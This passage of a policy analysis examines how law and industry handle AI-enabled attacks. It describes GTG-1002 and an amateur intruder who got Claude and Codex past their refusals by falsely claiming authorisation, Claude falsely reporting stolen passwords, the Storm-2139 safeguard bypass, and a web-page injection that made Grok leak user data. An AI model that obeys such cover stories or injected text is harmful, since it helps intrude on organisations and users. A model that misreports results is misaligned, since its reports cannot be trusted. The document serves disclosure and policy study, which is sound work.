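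Treating this tendency as the reportable vulnerability would have odd results. Criminals who used prompt injection against unrelated products built on the same model would all be exploiting one flaw, and the final report would be due only after a fix, which may never be complete. The result would also depend on who built the product, because the Act counts remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. Claude would therefore be part of a coding tool that Anthropic supplies, but probably not part of another company's tool that connects to Claude over the internet.

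Cline removed the agent, tightened its release process and replaced its credentials. Khan had recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and keeping release credentials out of its reach. These measures concerned what the agent could do and access, and none required a change to the model. In *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), AWS similarly attributed a later flaw to "improper trust boundary enforcement", which let commands hidden in a project run automatically once the user had trusted the project.

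It makes more sense for a reporting law to treat the permissions, rather than the model, as the vulnerability, because a manufacturer can fix them and a customer can check them. There should be an exception for a model update that makes a product much easier to attack by prompt injection than the previous version. If criminals exploit that weakness, the manufacturer should report it, because it has a version number, a starting date and a remedy, like any other software defect.

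## Manipulated models used to break into other organisations

The people affected by the Cline attack had chosen to install an AI tool, but an attacker can also jailbreak a model and direct it against organisations that have never used it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group doing this with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002.

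The group targeted roughly 30 organisations. The first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of the 30.

### What GTG-1002 got Claude to do

Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model, and it was also a jailbreak. This kind of jailbreak is hard to spot because companies do pay security firms to attack them, and much of that work looks the same as a real attack. The difference is whether the target has agreed, which Claude could not tell from the conversation. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection.

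Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a human spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests in its own records. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, so it is convincing that no human was directing each step. The exact percentage is harder to assess because outsiders cannot see the records.

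Claude also reported false successes, such as obtaining passwords that did not work and making important discoveries that were actually public information. The attackers therefore had to check its results. Anyone investigating the campaign afterwards would have to do the same, because a log entry reporting a stolen password does not prove that the model stole one.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned the accounts it found, worked with authorities, informed industry partners, and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". Its report does not name these bodies or give the number of targets Anthropic contacted. The number matters because Anthropic found signs that the group had handed continuing access to other teams. Banning the accounts would not remove those teams from a victim's network, so a victim that nobody had warned might still have had intruders.

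### The first notification in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, by its deputy director Francisco Pérez Bes, the agent looked for vulnerabilities in generic files and logged in successfully. It then searched the application for flaws on its own and found some that let it modify personal data and access invoices. The breach affected the integrity of the data as well as its confidentiality, so the organisation would have to work out which records were now false as well as who had seen the data.

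All of this came from the organisation that reported the breach, and Pérez Bes cautioned that the agency had not yet analysed it. The agency did not name the organisation or the model (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*). It said only that the AI agent used a well-known language model.

The agency did not describe a jailbreak either. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Simon Phillips, chief technology officer of the security company CybaVerse, argued that the case implies an attacker had jailbroken an advanced model or otherwise got round its safeguards. This is plausible if the model was a leading commercial one. But some well-known models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and train the safeguards away, and an attacker may also find a model that complies without being jailbroken. Pérez Bes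 warned that the use of a particular model did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider's systems.

Some coverage also described the agent as more independent than the agency did. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the agency's caveats but describes the agent as "acting on its own". The agent apparently chose many of its own steps, but the agency says a third party used it as an instrument.

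The breach described in the first notification may not have been the first to occur. An organisation that does not know an AI agent attacked it will report an ordinary break-in, so earlier cases could already be in the agency's files. Pérez Bes wrote that one notification could not establish a statistical trend.

### The victim and the developer see different halves

A victim's records show log-ins, commands and copied files, but rarely who or what was operating the attacker's computer. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security-testing tools, which would leave much the same traces if a human ran them. Great speed might suggest automation, but not necessarily a language model, because automated scanners are much older. The victim can therefore report the breach correctly without ever learning whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

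Anthropic, the developer, could see the false story and the requests that followed, so it could recognise the jailbreak and ban the accounts. But it had suffered no breach of its own. Its systems still worked and nobody had altered them. Some stolen data presumably passed through its servers, since Claude analysed it, but the attackers had put it there. Data protection law therefore puts the duty to notify on the victims. The newer state laws on frontier AI may require a developer to report the most serious cases.

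The developer and the victim each need the other's information. A victim may first learn of the breach from the developer's warning, which could start the victim's legal deadlines. The victim can check whether a file described as stolen in the model's output ever existed.

Outsiders occasionally obtain records of an intruder's sessions with AI tools. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an intruder with almost no hacking ability who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to break into at least 14 companies. He ran both tools from a server he had already broken into. The server's owner noticed and gave the intruder's working directory, which held records of more than 1,000 sessions, to contacts at the malware research group OALABS.

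Those records included the intruder's prompts and the models' reasoning. Claude refused nine times and Codex flagged one violation, but the intruder got past both by falsely claiming authorisation, much as GTG-1002 had. OALABS published its findings in June 2026. If the server had belonged to somebody else, the victims might have seen only 14 apparently unrelated break-ins.

The split disappears when the developer causes the break-in. According to Markovic, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during the company's own cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic was running the models, so nobody needed to trace an unknown attacker.

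### What a US victim has to report

Suppose a publicly traded chemical company in Ohio discovers on a Monday that an intruder has copied its pricing plans and the names and Social Security numbers of 800 employees at its California plant. By Thursday, its executives have decided that the theft matters to investors. The company does not know that the intruder used a jailbroken model.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | Main contents |
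| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors, through a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Wednesday of the following week | The incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company |
| California breach notice | The 800 employees, with a sample copy to the state attorney general | 30 days after discovery for the employees, and 15 days after their notice for the attorney general | What happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing, and what the employees can do |
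| CIRCIA report, if the law's final rule were in force and covered the company | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Thursday morning | The systems affected, the vulnerabilities exploited, the attacker's techniques, and anything known about the attacker's identity |

The SEC deadline is four business days after the company decides that the incident is material, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. The rule requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

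Early filings are often incomplete. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC cybersecurity disclosure trends* (2025) notes that a company must amend its filing when it obtains required information it initially lacked. River Financial Corporation filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and then amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells filing data. Companies can also disclose less serious incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events, so a count of Item 1.05 filings alone would miss them. Upbound Group used Item 8.01 in 2026, saying that its incidents were not material on the facts it then had.

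Item 1.05 may change. In April, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal it or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). One of them, the Independent Community Bankers of America, argues that published operational details can become a "roadmap for threat actors" (letter summarised in ICBA, 2026). That is a fair concern about describing an unrepaired weakness. But the rule already lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response, and other criminals would learn very little from a statement that the attacker had used a particular model.

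Every US state has its own breach law, and the law that applies usually depends on where the affected people live. The Ohio-based chemical company must follow California's rules for its California employees. State laws tend to be narrower than the GDPR. California's applies when an unauthorised person acquires listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, medical information and passwords that open an online account. Stolen pricing plans would not trigger it. The Spanish breach might not have triggered it either, if the invoices held only names, addresses and amounts, because altering a record is not the same as acquiring it.

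CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would create the broadest federal reporting duty. Organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and chemicals would have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 organisations covered by the proposed rule.

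The duty has not yet taken effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The draft is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, lists which organisations are covered and what reports must contain among the points still open to lobbying. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. The chemical company could report voluntarily, and what it submitted could be protected from public disclosure.

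### Whether anyone asks about the model

Neither Item 1.05 nor California's breach law specifically requires a company to disclose whether an AI model took part. The chemical company could mention one in its SEC filing if that were a material part of the incident, but investors will usually care more about what the theft cost. An employee whose Social Security number was stolen needs to know how to prevent fraud, and the model's name would not help with that.

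CISA has a better reason to ask about AI agents because the CIRCIA statute requires reports to describe the attacker's tactics and techniques, which could include using one. The statute's list of required contents does not mention AI, and until CISA publishes the final rule, it will be unclear whether the agency will ask about AI agents directly.

CISA's current form offers a similar opening. According to Mascellino, the version released in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It describes the attacker's activity using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, but lists it under the preparation stage, which victims seldom observe.

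The agency wants better data so that it can connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. GTG-1002 shows why this would help, since one group using one developer's model had about 30 targets. With little extra work, the agency could add an optional question about whether there is evidence that an AI agent took part, and what that evidence is. Asking for the evidence is essential because most victims would otherwise be guessing, and an organisation with poor passwords might prefer to tell its customers that an advanced AI was to blame.

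Spain's agency has so far focused on preparation. According to Constantin, it wants organisations to cover AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether procedures designed for human attackers are fast enough for an agent that probes several systems at once. Organisations can take these sensible precautions without knowing which model an attacker might use.

### The case for voluntary threat reports

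If victims cannot see the model and the law does not require details about it, most public knowledge of such attacks has to come from developers. Anthropic had suffered no breach, so breach laws did not require it to publish anything about GTG-1002. It said it published its report to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences, and that it would continue to release such reports. Google's threat intelligence group also publishes a regular AI Threat Tracker. According to Markovic, the edition for the third quarter of 2026 found attackers automating vulnerability scanning and password theft with less human involvement.

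These reports can contain information that breach notices would not provide, even taken together. Each GTG-1002 victim could have described its own intrusion but might not have known about the others, the cover story, or how Claude and its operators divided the work. A developer can also publish all this without naming the victims, which may make them more willing to cooperate.

The main objection is that the reports are selective. The developer chooses which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail, and a reader cannot tell what it left out. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how Claude is used, yet says that the case "likely reflects" behaviour across leading models. One developer's records are weak evidence for that. The GTG-1002 report also contains no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, so other organisations cannot use it to check their own logs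 for signs of the campaign.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. The GTG-1002 report argues that Anthropic should keep releasing models that attackers can misuse because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. That may well be true, but it is also convenient for a company that sells Claude. The report does admit, however, that attackers got past the model's safeguards with a simple false story for long enough to launch a campaign against major companies and governments, which a developer interested only in advertising would probably have left out.

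Publishing more cases helps but does not solve the problem. In its entry for Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, the malware library Malpedia also lists the company's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, and tags it with 37 GTG-style labels. That is much broader than a report on one spectacular campaign, but readers still cannot tell what share of the misuse Anthropic detected it covers. Chance discoveries like the OALABS case, which came to light through a hacked server and a personal acquaintance, cannot replace systematic reporting either.

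A developer could answer much of the objection by announcing a reporting rule in advance. It might, for example, commit to publishing the number of confirmed cases in which someone used its model to break into an outside organisation, along with how many of the victims it warned and how quickly. It could still withhold names and methods. Readers would then know the total number of confirmed cases as well as the details of the few the developer chose to describe.

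## Forbidden images made with and without stolen access: Storm-2139 and Grok

Each organisation that GTG-1002 broke into had a security incident of its own, but breach laws rarely help a person whose likeness appears in an abusive AI-made image. Two cases involved similar images but led to very different legal action. In the Storm-2139 case, people used stolen keys to enter a Microsoft service and got round its safeguards. Users of the social network X mostly just asked its chatbot, Grok, for the images.

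### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to show that it comes from a paying account. These keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI service, through which Microsoft sells the use of OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group responsible made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

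Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others supplied them to users, often for payment, and the users made the images. Making an abusive image required both a stolen key and what Microsoft called "deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards".

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It withheld the names of two suspects in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible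 criminal investigations.

These are one side's allegations, and there seem to have been no further public developments in the case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases through June 2026, reports only the seizure of the group's web domains. It mentions arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft probably had none to announce in this one.

The amended complaint makes seven claims. One is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Two are under a copyright law against breaking digital locks, because Microsoft regards its software, including the filters, as a protected work. The other four are for racketeering, trespass to Microsoft's computers, interference with its customers' contracts, and misuse of its trademark in the images' metadata.

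The hacking claim depends on the stolen keys and hardly at all on the images. Microsoft sued three of the defendants, Does 8 to 10, for hacking because they allegedly used the stolen access, even though they did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. If the whole group had made only landscapes, Microsoft would have had nearly the same claim, because outsiders would still have used computers they had no right to use and spent its customers' money.

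### Whether a jailbreak alone is a computer crime

Suppose a graphic designer pays for her own account with an image service and uses a jailbreak to make a picture that the model's safeguards should have blocked. Because she had authorization to use the service, a CFAA case against her would have to rest on the provisions that also forbid *exceeding* authorized access, not just access "without authorization". Exceeding authorized access means using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that one is not entitled to obtain or alter.

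The argument that she committed a crime starts from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court overturned the hacking conviction of a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his bad purpose did not matter. The Court called the test "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter a given part of a system or may not.

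A safety filter can be seen as a closed gate. The company built it in software, it applies to ordinary customers, and the designer got past it by deceit. The law professor Patricia Bellia argued in 2016 that technical barriers, rather than written terms, should set the limits of authorization, and a filter is a technical barrier. Microsoft made a similar argument in one of its copyright claims, alleging that by bypassing the filters the defendants had reached "portions of Microsoft's Azure software that would have otherwise been denied". It did not use this argument in its hacking claim. That claim could not have applied to the designer, because the CFAA provision Microsoft chose covers only access without authorization.

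Orin Kerr, also a law professor, makes the best argument for the other side. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), he proposed that access should count as unauthorized only when someone gets past an identity check, such as a password. A content filter instead checks what the designer asks for. After the jailbreak, she is still in her own account, using the model she paid to use. Neither Kerr nor Bellia was writing about language models, but Kerr's test fits them well.

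The CFAA's wording is also hard to apply here because it concerns information in the computer, and the designer's picture did not exist until the model made it. A jailbreak that extracted another customer's files would be much closer to the offence.

Filters would also make a poor boundary for a criminal law. They sometimes refuse harmless requests, and people often reword a refused request and try again. In *Van Buren* the Court was unwilling to criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", and rewording a refused request is commonplace.

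The argument against treating jailbreaking as hacking is stronger, at least where the jailbreak yields only new text or images, but the question is not settled. The Court left open whether contracts and policies can bar access as software can, and developers' terms nearly always forbid bypassing safeguards. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

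Even if the jailbreak wasn't a crime, the designer may have committed one through what she did with the picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI.

### What Grok's users had to get past

Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, which Musk also controls. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that this took only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which comes from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and is best read as an estimate.

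Simple requests were enough to get such images from Grok in large numbers, so most users did not need a jailbreak and nobody needed a stolen key. Some users may have used a jailbreak, since Musk suggested at the time that hostile prompts could occasionally make Grok do something unexpected.

By 15 January, X had told the UK's online safety regulator that it had introduced measures to stop people from using the Grok account to make intimate images. After that, someone who wanted the same image might have needed a jailbreak. Whether an image counts as the product of a jailbreak therefore depends on the safeguards in place when it was made, but the harm to the person in it is the same either way. A company with few safeguards will also have few jailbreaks to count, so a reporting rule based on jailbreaks alone would be easiest on the companies that took the least care.

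### The regulators who acted

Nobody had accessed Grok or X's systems without permission, so the authorities looked at what Grok produced, what precautions X had taken, and how X had used people's personal data.

| Authority | Law | Investigation announced | Main question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content, and children from pornography |
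| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | 26 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | UK data protection law | 3 February 2026 | Whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | 17 February 2026 | Whether X's European company processed personal data lawfully and built in suitable protections |

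Ofcom was responding to reports that people were using Grok's account to create and share the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. It did not learn of the problem from an incident report. Ofcom demanded an explanation from X in early January and opened its investigation when the first answer did not satisfy it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

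Outsiders could study how people used Grok because much of the activity was public. The research group AI Forensics based its study on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. A similar study of Storm-2139 would have been impossible for outsiders because its requests passed through private accounts and were visible mainly to Microsoft and Storm-2139 itself.

Neither online safety case appears close to a fine. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures in January but kept its investigation open. It must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it makes a final one. The final decision can carry a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

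The Commission's case was also still open in early December, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of the DSA. Another DSA case suggests how long it could take. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements in proceedings that began in April 2024. At that pace, the Grok case would reach the preliminary stage in the second half of 2028. Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

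Another weakness of online content law is that it mainly regulates the places where people share things. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that xAI first built Grok as a general-purpose assistant, and that embedding it in X gave it a much wider audience. This also brought it within Ofcom's reach. In January 2026, the Online Safety Act covered services on which users share content, search services and sites that publish pornography, but not every chatbot. Ofcom would have found it much harder to deal with a user who made the same image in a separate app and never posted it.

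Governments have since added rules aimed at the images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or needed to enforce the ones it had. The ban fills a gap because it applies to the tool whether or not anyone shares the result, but it will help little if each case takes years.

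### Whether Microsoft or X owed anyone a report

Storm-2139 was a security incident, but Microsoft probably did not have to notify a regulator. A company's API key is not normally personal data, and Microsoft alleges that the group used the keys to make images and use up customers' balances, not to read their files. If nobody accessed personal data, there was no personal data breach, and state breach laws would not apply either. A publicly listed customer would have had to tell investors only if its loss was material.

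The customers needed to know because each had to check what else its key gave access to. Microsoft cancelled and replaced the keys. It did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them, though it has publicly described them as exposed credentials collected from public sources. A customer whose programmers had left a key in published code would have had its own weakness to fix. If the same thing happened to European customers today, Microsoft would also have to consider NIS2's malicious-act test for cloud providers.

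X's position under the GDPR's 72-hour rule is almost the reverse. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and the harm here was far worse than in many breaches that companies must report, but the rule applies only if there was a breach of security. Grok left the original photograph unchanged and made a new one, using a function that X had chosen to offer. The data protection inquiries therefore concern whether X should have been processing the photographs this way at all.

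The DSA did require X to submit a report before anything went wrong. Very large platforms must assess their risks every year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X carried out and submitted such an assessment for Grok. A competent assessment would have considered sexualised images of real people, and the Commission could then have raised the problem before any victim reported it.

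US law comes closest to requiring an incident report when the images show children. An online provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child and applies whether or not the user needed a jailbreak. The DSA similarly requires hosting services to tell the police promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

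These reports exist to help identify offenders and protect children. US law lets the provider decide most of what they contain, and the provider need not explain why its model made the image. A company could therefore file thousands of correct reports without disclosing that one new feature made all the images. If the company had to identify the tool that made each image, when it knows, the recipients could notice such a pattern early.

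It is up to adults to report intimate images of themselves. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but that person must first find out that the image exists. No breach-notification rule required Microsoft or X to tell them.

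## What companies accept as a security report

In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper attached screenshots of several harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. xAI sent only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

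Barton-Cooper had used the right address. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, pays researchers who report security flaws, but it excludes problems with the model itself and directs those reports to a safety mailbox. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises to "take every report seriously".

xAI was also slow to deal with a flaw that plainly concerned security. On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told it that a web page could make Grok leak a user's data. This was an indirect prompt injection, and the user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. In Adversa's demonstration, Grok sent out the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19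 August. Adversa published its findings the next day without the working attack text.

Adversa had also tried the technique on Google's Gemini, where it produced forbidden text instead of a leak. Adversa never reported this to Google, because Google's disclosure programme does not accept jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

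### What 264 companies' policies cover

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods examined how 264 companies handle security reports. They chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, then searched company websites, search engines and the platforms that run bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). At 96 companies (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws explicitly.

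Ten of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it (71%), compared with three of the 11 that mention jailbreaking (27%). The others exclude such reports. These samples are too small to show much about the AI industry as a whole. A company whose policy never mentions AI may still accept such reports. The makers of the coding tool Cursor had such a policy, yet they fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through Cursor's agent.

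Companies were most consistent about flaws defined by their effect on data or systems. Nine policies accepted reports of improper access to data, and none excluded them. Policies were split on harmful output, which ten accepted and twelve excluded. The most common reasons for excluding an AI flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact and that the model was behaving as expected.

Piao and colleagues compare a model that produces harmful text to a spell-checker, which will correct an abusive letter without anyone calling that a bug. The comparison works for rude or false text but less well for text about weapons, because a model might supply a step that its user could not work out, whereas a spell-checker adds no knowledge to the letter.

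The study also compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these companies in the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, although few policies accept reports of either. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a leak that a company has quietly repaired. The mismatch between policies and incidents may be smaller than these figures suggest.

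### How five developers divide safety from security

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it does to somebody other than the attacker. An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft lists harmful content separately, including hate speech, sexual material and weapons information that is not readily available to the public. It decides whether to investigate these cases but gives them no severity rating.

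Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for qualifying security flaws. It typically pays nothing for reports of harmful content or for injections that affect only the person who typed them. Researchers can still report harmful content through the portal they use for security flaws, by selecting "AI derived harm".

Google has drawn a similar line for years. Google (2023) accepted injections that secretly changed a victim's account and rejected jailbreaks in a user's "own session". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme it launched in October 2025 excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks. The exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because Google still pays up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data, and these are the main effects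 of a serious prompt injection.

OpenAI treats these attacks as a safety matter. In March 2026, it added a safety bounty to its existing security bounty. The new bounty covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold excludes flukes, but it is high for attacks that criminals can send in bulk. An injection that works 10% of the time would still compromise about 100 of every 1,000 assistants that read it.

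In an early 2026 contact file for researchers, xAI called both prompt injection and jailbreaking "model safety issues" and directed reports of them to the safety mailbox. Read literally, that instruction would have sent the Grok leak to the address from which Barton-Cooper got an automated reply. Adversa also reported the leak through xAI's bounty program on HackerOne, with little more success. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher whose earlier reports of such leaks xAI had closed as "Informational" after weeks of questions.

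Anthropic runs a closed bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to a US export control order, it also opened a channel for anyone to report jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks.

| Company | Where a researcher can report a dangerous jailbreak | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | The portal for security flaws, under "AI derived harm" | Typically none |
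| Google | Feedback tools inside the product | None |
| OpenAI | Private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, for accepted applicants | Yes |
| Anthropic | A closed bounty for weapons of mass destruction, and an open channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Yes for the closed bounty, none for the open channel |
| xAI | A safety mailbox | None |

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

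Google told SecurityWeek that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained why in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The feedback tools inside Google's products record details that its safety teams need to diagnose these issues, such as the model version and the user's context. Fixing them then requires long-term training of the whole model, whereas a security team can often repair a single flaw.

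Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the remedy need not take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for illegal content carries a notice that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither has space for a researcher to explain a method that works on many requests.

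Google is probably right that nobody will soon train a model to resist every jailbreak, but that is a weak reason to reject a report of one dangerous jailbreak. Security teams routinely fix individual flaws without making their software invulnerable. The argument about missing details is even weaker, because Google could ask researchers to include the conversation's identification number, as Microsoft does for Copilot reports.

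A better reason to exclude jailbreaks is that people can produce trivial ones endlessly. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it does not want reported. A company could limit the volume by accepting only jailbreaks above a published level of severity. Paying for them is also feasible. 0DIN, an independent bounty programme, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting a model's learned parameters. Its *Program Scope* treats getting past the safeguards as crossing a security boundary.

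### What researchers must keep secret

Companies that pay for jailbreaks usually require researchers to keep them confidential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's closed bounty forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Anthropic's cyberattack channel doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers who use it can warn other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

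Microsoft's terms for security flaws fall between the two. The *Bounty Program Guidelines* require a researcher to keep a flaw confidential until Microsoft has fixed it. The researcher may then describe it in general terms, but must wait another 30 days before publishing details that would help attackers. The guidelines set no deadline for the fix, and a researcher who imposes one loses the bounty. Adversa waited 11 weeks for xAI before it published. It would have forfeited any bounty if it had been reporting to Microsoft and had announced an 11-week deadline in advance.

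Some secrecy is clearly necessary, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help a terrorist. Publishing one before it is fixed would be reckless, but hiding its discovery after the fix is much harder to justify. Strict confidentiality agreements can also leave other companies exposed, because a researcher who has signed one developer's agreement may not be free to warn others whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

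Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful replies secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but the terms they propose are close to those security researchers have long had. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign away their freedom to speak just to tell a company what is wrong with it.

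Researchers who stay outside these programmes take a legal risk, because jailbreaking breaks the developer's terms and US courts have not settled whether a jailbreak alone can count as hacking. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. However, a safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

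### Why jailbreaks fit the CVE catalogue badly

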